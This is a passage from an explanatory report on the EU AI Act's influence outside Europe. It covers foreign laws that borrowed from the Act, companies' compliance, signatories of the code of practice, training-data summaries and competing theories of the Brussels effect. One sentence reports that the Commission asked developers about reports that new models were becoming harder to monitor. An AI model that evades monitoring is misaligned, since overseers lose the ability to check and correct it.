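South Korea's ministry published its lenient draft rules two months before the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Koreans had also been debating whether to postpone their own law. The country's human rights commission opposed a postponement on 1 September 2025, and the law later took effect on schedule. Vietnam's legislature passed its law three weeks after the European Commission's proposal. Reports on the delay of Brazil's bill cite the elections and the negotiations with the Senate.

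Australia's Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, recommended pausing mandatory safeguards in August, before the European Commission made its proposal. The government dropped the safeguards 13 days after that proposal, but the earlier recommendation suggests that the EU may not have prompted the decision.

Park presents the EU's proposal as part of a wider turn toward lighter regulation, along with the end of Canada's bill and President Trump's campaign against state AI laws. This is more plausible than the EU having prompted the other changes, because worries about competitiveness could have led each government to act separately.

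The delay directly affects the EEA countries because they are adopting a law that the EU has now amended. It has also put some countries that modeled their laws on the Act ahead of the EU. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI began almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties for hiring or credit software will, so Korean regulators have no European enforcement to learn from. If the delay influences a major law, it will most likely be Brazil's, because Brazilian deputies are still writing their version.

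### Where each country stands

Statuses are for December 2026 unless the table gives an earlier date.

| Country | Instrument | What it borrowed | What it left out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | The AI Act, through the EEA Agreement | Everything relevant to the single market | Little or nothing | Norway published a draft law in June 2025 |
| Türkiye | Bill of June 2024 | Risk-based approach; the EU's fine figures, in lira | Most of the detailed duties | Introduced June 2024 |
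| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Risk categories, most bans, high-risk list | CE marking; fines based on worldwide turnover | Passed by the Senate; in the Chamber in November 2026 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Risk-based approach, large fines | A list of high-risk uses in the original text | Lapsed January 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | High-risk areas, risk management, human oversight, transparency | Bans, CE marking, large fines | In force since January 2026; no fines in the first year |
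| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 decree | Prohibited and high-risk uses | Strong supervision | Decree in force since January 2026, in stages |
| Vietnam | AI law of December 2025 | Risk levels, separate roles, conformity assessment | The EU's scale of fines | In force since March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | AI law of November 2025 | Risk levels and many of the bans | Fines based on worldwide turnover | In force since January 2026 |
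| Chile | Government bill of May 2024 | Four risk levels, including a banned one | Depends on the final text | In the Senate in May 2026 |
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | No clear borrowing | Bans, high-risk duties, penalties | In force |
| Switzerland | Council of Europe convention and sector laws | Aims to be compatible with EU rules | A general AI law on the EU model | Draft bill due by the end of 2026 |
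| UK, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand | Existing laws and voluntary guidance | No general structure | A general AI law | No equivalent of the AI Act |

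## Do companies outside Europe follow the EU AI Act?

Many large technology companies outside Europe follow parts of the AI Act, mostly because they do business in the EU and the law applies to them there. There is much less evidence that they choose to extend its rules to customers elsewhere, which the de facto Brussels effect would require. Most predictions of this effect concern high-risk systems, so researchers cannot test them properly until the Act's duties for those systems begin in December 2027.

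### When one version is cheaper than two

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the AI Act was still a draft, divides a company's decision about whether to apply the Act worldwide into two steps. The company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays in that market, it then decides whether to sell the compliant version of its product everywhere or keep a different one outside the EU.

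A company that complies with the AI Act in the EU must then decide whether to apply the same rules to customers elsewhere or make a second version for them. The initial cost of compliance doesn't affect this decision, because the company has to pay it either way. Instead, the company compares the cost of a second version with the added cost of applying the EU's rules elsewhere, including any sales lost because customers there like the compliant version less. For a second version, it would have to build and maintain the product, work out which customers should get it, and show that it meets other countries' rules.

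Suppose a company has already made its hiring software comply with the Act. Extending the same safeguards to customers outside the EU would cost €300,000 a year, and maintaining a separate version for them would cost €500,000. If sales are the same either way, the company saves €200,000 a year by selling one version. If the safeguards abroad cost €800,000 a year instead, keeping two versions would be cheaper.

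Software is cheap to copy, but some safeguards need staff, so a company that had to hire more people to oversee its system as it gained customers would pay much more to follow the Act worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung compare this with content moderation at Facebook, which employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators, according to one 2021 report.

The cost of a separate EU version depends largely on how early in development it has to diverge. If the Act requires more representative training data, a company may have to train two models. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is much easier to limit to the EU, since the company can add it at the end and show it only to visitors with European internet addresses. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit its Autopilot system in the EU after a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, and left cars elsewhere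 unchanged.

One of the Act's requirements could encourage companies to make separate versions. Training data for a high-risk system must take account of where people will use the system. If regulators read this as a demand for mostly European data, the resulting model might work less well elsewhere.

### Which systems the forecasts covered

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. In a 2022 paper for Brookings, Alex Engler expected a more limited effect. The table compares their forecasts and gives the dates when the EU's rules apply.

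| Kind of system or rule | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler | EU rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Likely | Likely, though foreign companies and governments would help shape the standards | August 2028 |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible but uncertain | Likely on international platforms, much less so for local systems | December 2027 |
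| Credit scoring | Unlikely | No separate forecast; little effect on localized software in general | December 2027 |
| Government uses | Unlikely | At most an inspiration to other countries | December 2027 |
| Chatbot notices | Possible | Likely on websites, less so in phone apps | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | No forecast | August 2025 |
| Original bans | Mostly unlikely | Mostly confined to the EU | February 2025 |

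Medical devices are the clearest case of companies following the EU AI Act outside Europe, because manufacturers usually sell one version worldwide and a separate version could mean repeating expensive safety studies. Companies have much less reason to follow the Act elsewhere in credit scoring, which is mostly done by national or regional companies under rules that already differ between countries.

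Engler distinguished hiring platforms from ordinary hiring software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to separate a European model from the rest. A vendor that builds a new model for each employer and region could follow the Act in Europe alone. It might keep logs everywhere, since that costs little once the feature exists, but it would have less reason to pay for human oversight in countries that don't require it.

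The two forecasts differ most on chatbots, even though both assume that a notice is cheap to add. Engler concluded that companies would not bother to build a separate chatbot for Europeans, so the notice would appear on most websites worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that showing the notice only in Europe is also cheap. They expected companies to use it elsewhere only if customers valued it or resented a double standard.

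Researchers could now test this by visiting the same websites from inside and outside the EU. However, a notice on an American website might have another cause, because a 2018 California law requires some online bots to identify themselves.

Even a strong Brussels effect for high-risk systems would not affect most AI. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that these systems make up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They thought companies might also apply the high-risk requirements to other products if customers came to see them as the gold standard for responsible AI.

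### Companies that cite the AI Act

The best-known figures on companies' response come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company. The foundation and UNESCO collect data on how businesses govern AI, and their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies. The researchers used a language model to search the companies' annual reports, policies and websites for explicit statements, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could also correct or add to their entries.

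The foundation published a separate analysis of the companies that cite the AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the following approximate numbers from that analysis.

- The sample contained 2,973 companies, one more than in the main report.
- About 386 of them (13%) said they followed a formal AI governance framework.
- About 205 of those (53%) cited the AI Act.
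- About 96 of those (47%) had their headquarters outside the EU.

Companies from outside the EU that cited the Act make up about 3% of the sample. Roughly 34 of them are American, and about 18 of those are in information technology (IT). One in five American IT companies in the sample cited the Act, the highest rate of any American sector.

The 47% figure overstates the Act's influence abroad because most companies in the sample are based outside the EU. At least 16% of the EU companies cited the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others. These percentages are bounds because the foundation's count of 676 companies in Europe, which excludes the United Kingdom, includes some in non-EU countries such as Switzerland and Norway.

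The foundation also chose companies partly for their market value and number of employees. In its data, large companies are more likely to have an AI strategy and dedicated staff for AI governance, so the share citing the Act is probably lower among businesses in general.

#### Citing the Act and complying with it

A company may cite the Act without complying with it, or comply without mentioning it in public documents, so the 3% is not an estimate of how many foreign companies follow the Act. The researchers looked for public statements and did not inspect any AI systems, and the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect.

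Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it". This confuses where a company is based with whether the law applies to it. As the article later explains, the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems or output people use in the EU. It probably covers many of the 96 companies for this reason, so not all of them follow it voluntarily. To identify those that do, researchers would need to know which companies apply the Act to systems with no connection to the EU.

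The foundation called the pattern a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but strongest where companies have most to gain in the European market. The concentration in technology fits that explanation, but it would also appear if companies were only obeying a law that applied to them.

The non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than the EU ones on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. But 49.4% of EU companies offered AI literacy or reskilling programs, compared with 40.6% of the non-EU group. These results don't show that the Act improved governance abroad, because an American company that discusses European law in its public documents probably already has a large compliance department. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

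There is better evidence for the GDPR than for the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis that found 58% of popular websites offered American users, whom the GDPR did not protect, both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. A similar study of the AI Act might test whether a rejected job applicant in Ohio can get the same explanation as one in Munich.

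#### Citations of American frameworks

The voluntary NIST framework came a distant second, cited by 12% of the companies that followed a framework, or about 46 companies, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Another 10% cited international technical standards on AI from ISO and its partner body, the IEC, and 43.6% cited something else, including internal or non-standard approaches. These shares overlap because some companies cited more than one source.

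The foundation argued that the gap between the AI Act and the alternatives shows the value of binding rules. This is plausible, since a company that risks a fine has good reason to study the law. But the Act has also had far more publicity than the NIST framework, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

The survey's findings on frameworks do not mention the Blueprint. If any company cited it, the researchers presumably counted it under "other". There is also no well-documented case of a company adopting the Blueprint's five principles as its own policy. Some companies may have borrowed from it without saying so, as OMB and the Philippine legislators did, but an internal policy is much harder to check than a public memorandum or bill.

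### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the clearest evidence of what American AI developers have agreed to do. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models.

About 26 companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including eight American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright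 requirements.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Refusing to sign the EU code of practice does not exempt a company from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

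The accusation has some basis, because the code is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties. The signatures therefore show that American developers want to stay in the European market and prefer the Commission's route to compliance, but not that they would have accepted the same rules without a law.

The code could still affect people outside Europe. A developer usually tests a model before release and then offers it in many countries, so if the EU's rules lead the developer to find and fix a dangerous flaw, users in Canada or India benefit too. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted something similar for general-purpose models, because changes made during training are expensive to confine to one region.

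It is hard to tell how much of this testing the EU caused. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. Some of the practices in the code would therefore exist without it.

### What developers have published and reported

The AI Act's training data rule is a better test of compliance, because anyone can check whether a company has published the required summary. The rule took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. During that time, some companies published only a paragraph or two, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*.

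More summaries had appeared by 2 August 2026, when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 and thought that another 20 models should have had one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) grades them mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These are the lab's own grades, not a regulator's rulings, but the report describes specific omissions.

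Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the Commission's template asks for them. A newspaper would learn little from these summaries about whether a developer had used its articles. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. It had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Sol is based on Luna.

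The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had recently released prominent models. The Act has therefore mainly influenced American and European developers of general-purpose models.

These summaries have some effect outside the EU because they are public. An author in Kenya can read the same document as an author in France, even if a company chooses not to extend European rights to Kenya, and this access would be difficult to prevent.

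American developers also answer to the Commission for safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If the companies train or test their models differently as a result, users everywhere could be affected. But this is direct regulation of foreign companies, not voluntary adoption, because the Commission was enforcing a law that already applied to them.

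### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have sometimes responded to EU rules by keeping a product out of Europe or delaying it there. Google offered its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. A month later, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over using personal data to train AI.

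These decisions show that a company can treat Europe separately even when it offers much the same product everywhere else. They are not evidence that the AI Act drives products away, because none of them was mainly about the Act. Apple and Google later launched in the EU, which suggests they found a delay worthwhile but did not want to give up the market.

The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules by changing only their European services, but argues that running separate systems of AI governance may prove too complicated and legally risky. That could be true of internal procedures, such as documenting models, even if a company switches individual features on or off by country. For example, a company might keep one set of records worldwide but give an explanation only to its European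 users.

*Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. The evidence from companies so far supports this finding, although the Act's duties most likely to change hiring software and medical devices do not yet apply.

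## Why did the AI Act travel further, and why not further still?

Companies outside Europe follow the AI Act mainly because it is law in a market they want to stay in. Foreign legislators borrowed from it because the EU promoted its rules and published a detailed text just as other countries were looking for one. The Blueprint had no legal force, and nobody promoted it abroad. Most countries that borrowed from the AI Act have taken only parts of it, partly because it relies heavily on European institutions and the EU offers no direct reward for copying it.

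### Legal force

The AI Act has influenced companies more than the Blueprint has, mainly because it is legally binding. American developers published summaries of their training data because the Act requires them to, while there is no well-documented case of a company adopting the Blueprint's five principles as its own policy.

The AI Act's legal force explains much less about its influence on governments. The Act does not bind foreign legislatures, and several borrowed from it before it bound anyone. The Philippine bill repeats wording from the Commission's 2021 draft, and the Turkish bill uses a fine from the provisional deal of December 2023. In Brazil, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, the member of the lower house responsible for an earlier AI bill named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for proposed changes. That was in 2022 at the latest, when the AI Act had no more legal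 force than the Blueprint.

The EU's draft may have been a more attractive model because legislators could reasonably expect it to become law, whereas nobody had started a legislative process for the Blueprint.

### The OECD principles as a counterexample

The OECD's 2019 AI principles are not binding, but more governments have endorsed them than have copied the AI Act. The first 42 governments to endorse them, in May 2019, included the United States under President Trump. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text.

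Endorsing a principle commits a government to little, so its later actions are better evidence of the principle's influence. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* counts more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles, in over 70 jurisdictions, by May 2023. This figure probably overstates the principles' influence, because governments report the initiatives themselves and a national strategy can match ideas as general as fairness and safety without being influenced by the OECD. The same method would also have overstated the Blueprint's effect on federal departments.

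The OECD's definition of an AI system, which both the EU and the Council of Europe adopted, is stronger evidence. The OECD updated the definition in its Recommendation in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal, so the negotiators had a current version to use.

The EU has also spread ideas through soft law. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry association, said it had drawn on the guidelines for its own principles. The link to the OECD principles is less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report by the digital rights group Access Now, which suggests that many of the experts' concepts reached those principles, but the experts and the OECD were working at the same time, so ideas could have moved in either direction.

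The NIST framework is also voluntary, yet Singapore, Japan and Australia have all worked with it, so the Blueprint's non-binding status cannot fully explain why it had so little influence abroad. The table compares the backing each document had.

| Document | Binding? | Who backed it | Who maintains it | What others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Blueprint | No | One US administration | Nobody since January 2025 | Five principles and a handbook of about 40 pages |
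| OECD AI principles | No | 42 governments at adoption | The OECD | A definition of AI, five principles and five recommendations to governments |
| NIST framework | No | Congress, which called for it, and two administrations | NIST | Four functions for organizing risk management |
| AI Act | Yes, in stages | The European Parliament and the member states | EU institutions | Definitions, bans, duties and fines |

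The clearest difference between the Blueprint and the other two voluntary texts is that the OECD and NIST kept working on theirs. Four years after adopting its principles, the OECD published a review of how countries were carrying them out. In 2024 it formed a combined partnership with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. The OECD says the combined partnership had 46 member countries by February 2026. NIST worked with other governments to match its framework to their guidance.

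No institution was responsible for updating the Blueprint or helping foreign governments apply it. Four documents are too few to show how much each of these advantages contributed, especially as the OECD and NIST had several at once.

### Access to a large market

The EU has more than 400 million inhabitants, and its output per person is more than twice the world average (Almada, 2025, *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*). Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that it accounts for 5% to 20% of worldwide spending on AI. The American developers that signed the code of practice had good reason to protect their access to the EU market.

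The United States is an even larger market than the EU, but its size did not help the Blueprint spread abroad because OSTP set no conditions for selling in the US.

Access to the EU market is a poor explanation for why other countries borrowed from the AI Act. A Vietnamese company that sells hiring software in Germany has to follow the Act whether or not Vietnam has a similar law. If trade with the EU led countries to copy the Act, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which both trade heavily with the EU, should have been among the first. Both declined to copy it, while Kazakhstan and Peru borrowed from it.

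Bradford's theory also predicts that companies will lobby for EU rules at home, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clearly reported case. After the EU introduced a scheme for environmental audits, companies that followed it campaigned for a similar international standard, which ISO adopted in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft later called for an American privacy law like the GDPR, but Congress has not passed one.

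Companies can also lobby against EU-style rules, as Almada points out and as they did in Brazil.

### A text that legislators can copy

The AI Act gave legislators in other countries legal text they could adapt. Drafters in Türkiye could copy its fines and change the currency, and drafters in Kazakhstan could adopt several of its bans. The Blueprint had no fines or regulator for them to copy.

Legislators in the Philippines and New York turned the Blueprint's wording into bills with little effort. Those bills have not become law, but many bills based on the AI Act have not either.

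The Philippine drafters had both models available, and their substitute bill combines rights like the Blueprint's with enforcement rules like the EU's. The Blueprint was good enough as a list of rights, but legislators needed another source for enforcement rules, and the AI Act was the most complete one.

### A document for the American public

OSTP's Blueprint, subtitled "Making Automated Systems Work for the American People", says little about cooperation with other countries. The main international item in the White House's launch-day fact sheet was an AI action plan for USAID, the US development agency.

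The EU wanted to influence rules abroad from the start. Almada quotes the Commission's 2021 aim to "spearhead the development of new ambitious global norms". Siegmann and Anderljung argue that foreign legislators are more likely to copy an EU rule if they share the concern behind it, if the EU regulates first, and if the EU promotes it. The CE mark, they say, spread partly because the EU promoted it worldwide. The Blueprint addressed widely shared concerns, but it came out after the EU's draft and no one promoted it abroad.

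A text written for a domestic audience can still spread abroad. The Fair Information Practice Principles, now part of privacy laws around the world, began in a report for the US government. The OECD included similar principles in its 1980 privacy guidelines. The Blueprint's American focus therefore mattered less than the lack of an institution like the OECD to promote it abroad.

### Surviving a change of government

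The Blueprint was on the White House website for only 27 months before Trump's officials removed it. The AI Act has survived a European election and a new Commission. Parliament and the Council must both vote to change it, so a foreign government that uses it as a model can expect most of it to last.

The NIST framework also fits this explanation, since the Trump administration kept it while planning to edit it. But the Blueprint's removal came too late to explain its lack of influence before 2025. In its first 27 months, the only well-documented foreign copying was in the Philippines. Less than two years after the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, Brazil's jurists had written a bill that drew on it.

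Philippine representatives copied from the Blueprint in House Bill 13, which they filed after the text had been removed from the White House website. An archived document is as easy to copy as a current one, but a government that has withdrawn a document will not send officials abroad to recommend it.

### Pagallo on the Act's complexity

The AI Act's detail made it useful to legislators but hard to copy as a whole. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, attributes this to a "patchwork effect". As CEPA summarizes his argument, the EU combined product safety checks, tests for effects on fundamental rights, and voluntary codes in a single law that even European lawyers struggle to interpret. Crum writes that Pagallo also doubts the Act's global impact because it has many ambiguities and the technology may quickly overtake it.

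The institutions that the AI Act requires are a more convincing obstacle to its spread than its length. The GDPR spread widely with 99 articles, only 14 fewer than the AI Act. Almada describes a network of EU bodies, national regulators and private organizations that other countries might struggle to reproduce. A country can easily copy the duty to use representative data into its law, but it also needs standards bodies to explain the duty and inspectors who can check a model. Even the EU has not produced most of its standards on time.

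The AI Act's complexity has encouraged countries such as South Korea and Peru to adopt parts of it instead of ignoring it. Pagallo's argument therefore better explains why no country has copied the whole Act than why the UK and Japan decided not to copy it at all.

### Almada and Radu on product safety

*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the AI Act could spread abroad without achieving what the EU wanted from it. The argument starts with the EU's limited powers. It can legislate only where its treaties allow, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis for a law. The Commission therefore based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market, and used a model it knew well from product safety.

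Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. That works for a lift door that may crush someone's hand, but less well for a hiring tool that slightly lowers every older applicant's score. If hundreds of employers use the tool, those small reductions could keep people out of work for years. Almada and Radu argue that providers can easily miss such cumulative harms. They also object that private standards bodies, whose technical debates are seldom open to the public, will decide much of what protecting rights means in practice.

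Other countries or companies that adopt this model may adopt its gaps too. Buyers might assume that a system that meets EU standards also respects people's rights, and developers might neglect anything the standards leave out. Almada and Radu call this the "Brussels side effect". They still expected the rules for high-risk systems and the most capable models to influence practice abroad, so their warning is mainly about the consequences of that influence.

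The same weakness could also slow the Act's spread. Companies have the most reason to follow one country's rules everywhere if those rules are the strictest. If other countries add stronger rights, a company that complies with the AI Act still has more work to do there, so the EU standard saves it less money.

The Act's spread so far partly supports this argument. Brazil's senators, for example, added individual rights that the AI Act lacks. Most countries can do this because they don't share the EU's limits on legislating about rights. For that reason, Almada and Radu thought foreign legislators were less likely than companies to reproduce the problem. South Korea's law protects some affected people less well than the EU's, but its government deliberately chose a weaker version.

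They were also worried about the Council of Europe's AI convention, which could have made up for the AI Act's gaps. In November 2022 the EU authorized the Commission to negotiate on its behalf and keep the treaty consistent with the Act. A draft of the Commission's instructions called for a risk-based approach and an important role for technical standards. The final convention relies more on general principles than the AI Act does, so the EU did not turn it into a copy of the Act.

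### Mutual learning

Crum argues in the Internet Policy Review that experimentalist governance, in which regulators borrow selectively from one another, fits AI better than the Brussels effect does. Privacy law existed before the internet, so regulators knew roughly what they were protecting when they wrote privacy rules. They are much less certain about what AI will do.

Crum thinks the AI Act suits that process because so much of it is procedural. It requires providers to manage risks and document their choices but often leaves the details to later standards. It also divides supervision between national authorities and the Commission. Crum thinks one of these two systems may eventually prevail, and doubts that other countries will copy both.

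He expected specific rules, particularly the bans, to spread more easily. Kazakhstan's law and Brazil's bill fit that prediction, but South Korea's law does not, because it has procedural duties such as risk management and no bans.

Crum also expects a weak effect through companies. Social networks become more useful as more people join them, which favors a few global platforms, but a business can often replace one AI model with another. He therefore expects a fragmented market in which providers can easily adapt products to each country. Almada and Radu emphasize that smaller companies build on models from a few large developers and cannot easily create a European version of those models. Both could be right, since Crum's argument is mostly about applications and theirs is mostly about the models those applications are built on.

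The mutual-learning account fits the pattern of partial copying well, but governments have learned little from results so far. Siegmann and Anderljung use a distinction from political science between "learning", in which a government copies a rule after it has worked elsewhere, and "imitation", in which it copies the rule before anyone knows whether it works. The countries that borrowed the AI Act's high-risk rules were imitating, because those rules had not taken effect. The EU has postponed them until December 2027, which also delays the evidence that other regulators could learn from.

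### Compliance costs

Costs give governments another reason to choose lighter rules. CEPA points out that European companies must do much of the compliance work before they can sell a high-risk system, while the UK and Japan let companies release a product and monitor it afterwards. CEPA exaggerates when it says start-ups must pay auditors, since most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own compliance.

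Critics also think EU-style laws are a bad fit for poorer countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that laws modeled on the GDPR have made innovation more expensive in those countries. But in 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung reviewed the evidence on the GDPR's effects on innovation and small companies and found it weak and inconclusive.

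It is hard to tell how far the AI Act explains any one company's withdrawal from the EU. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, which offers medical AI to American doctors, left the EU and the UK because of regulatory risk. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act cannot be the whole reason.

Governments have acted on their worries about costs, whatever the true costs are. South Korea, for example, chose lighter rules. But not every country has dropped the expensive parts, since Vietnam requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems.

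### Pressure from Washington

The second Trump administration treats EU digital rules as an attack on American companies. Almada cites an early 2025 presidential action that objected to such rules as unfair. At the Paris AI summit that February, the United States and the UK refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and every EU country supported. Crum notes that even this statement, which shares many of the AI Act's concerns, did not explicitly name the Act as a major inspiration.

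American pressure cannot explain the earliest refusals to follow the EU. The British government rejected the EU's approach in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. American pressure also did not stop Kazakhstan and Vietnam from passing their laws in late 2025. It could still discourage countries that depend on American trade or technology, but there is no documented case of a government abandoning an EU-style AI law for this reason.

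American pressure may have had more effect in Brussels. According to Crum, it and similar demands from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider a pause in 2025. But standards were missing and national authorities were unprepared, so the EU might have postponed the rules even without American complaints.

### No reward for an equivalent law

The EU lets personal data flow more freely to countries whose privacy laws it deems adequate, which gave other countries a concrete reason to copy the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that the proposed AI Act had no such arrangement, and the final Act has none either. A South Korean company can receive customer data from France without extra safeguards because the EU has recognized Korean privacy law as adequate. But if the same company sells hiring software in France, it will have to meet all the AI Act's requirements,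 even if Korean AI law closely resembles them.

The nearest substitute is Article 39 of the AI Act, which lets assessors in a non-EU country certify systems if that country has an agreement with the EU. An exporter could then use an assessor at home but would still have to meet EU requirements. Most providers of Annex III systems would gain nothing, because they don't need an outside assessor.

The reward probably helped the GDPR, but it cannot explain all of the law's influence. Siegmann and Anderljung count 14 jurisdictions with EU approval in 2022, when 145 countries had comprehensive privacy laws. Some of the others may have hoped for approval later. Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* explains that many countries find it difficult to meet the required standard of "essential equivalence" with EU law. A similar scheme for AI might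 therefore attract only governments with enough money and expertise to qualify.

### Is it too early to judge?

The AI Act's defenders think its critics are judging it too early. The opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that access to the EU market, the Act's reach beyond Europe and its large fines could still make it the global default. Almada is more doubtful, but adds that the Act may influence other countries in ways that don't appear in the text of their laws. For example, judges elsewhere might follow the EU's Court of Justice when they interpret their own AI rules, and companies might use European technical standards in other countries.

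Both sides can cite the history of privacy law. The EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995. A 2012 study cited by Siegmann and Anderljung examined 33 privacy laws from outside Europe and found that 19 had at least seven of ten features that set the directive apart from earlier international texts. The study came 17 years after the directive, whereas the AI Act has been in force for 28 months.

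The GDPR's influence abroad showed much sooner than the AI Act's. It began to apply in May 2018, and in 2019 and 2020, 13 more countries adopted privacy laws and another 13 revised theirs, almost all under its influence. The AI Act has nothing close to that record. But the GDPR built on more than two decades of European privacy law that many countries had already copied, and the AI Act had no such predecessor.

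The argument that it is too early to judge the AI Act's influence abroad is stronger for some parts of the Act than for others. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can observe how companies respond to them. But the bans have applied since February 2025, and several wealthy democracies have already studied the EU's approach and chosen another.

Those choices could change after a serious accident. CEPA suggests that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle might lead politicians to look for a ready-made law. That didn't happen when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but there was no general AI law to copy then. After a similar accident now, governments could choose between several models, including South Korea's law, which is simpler than the AI Act and already applies in full.
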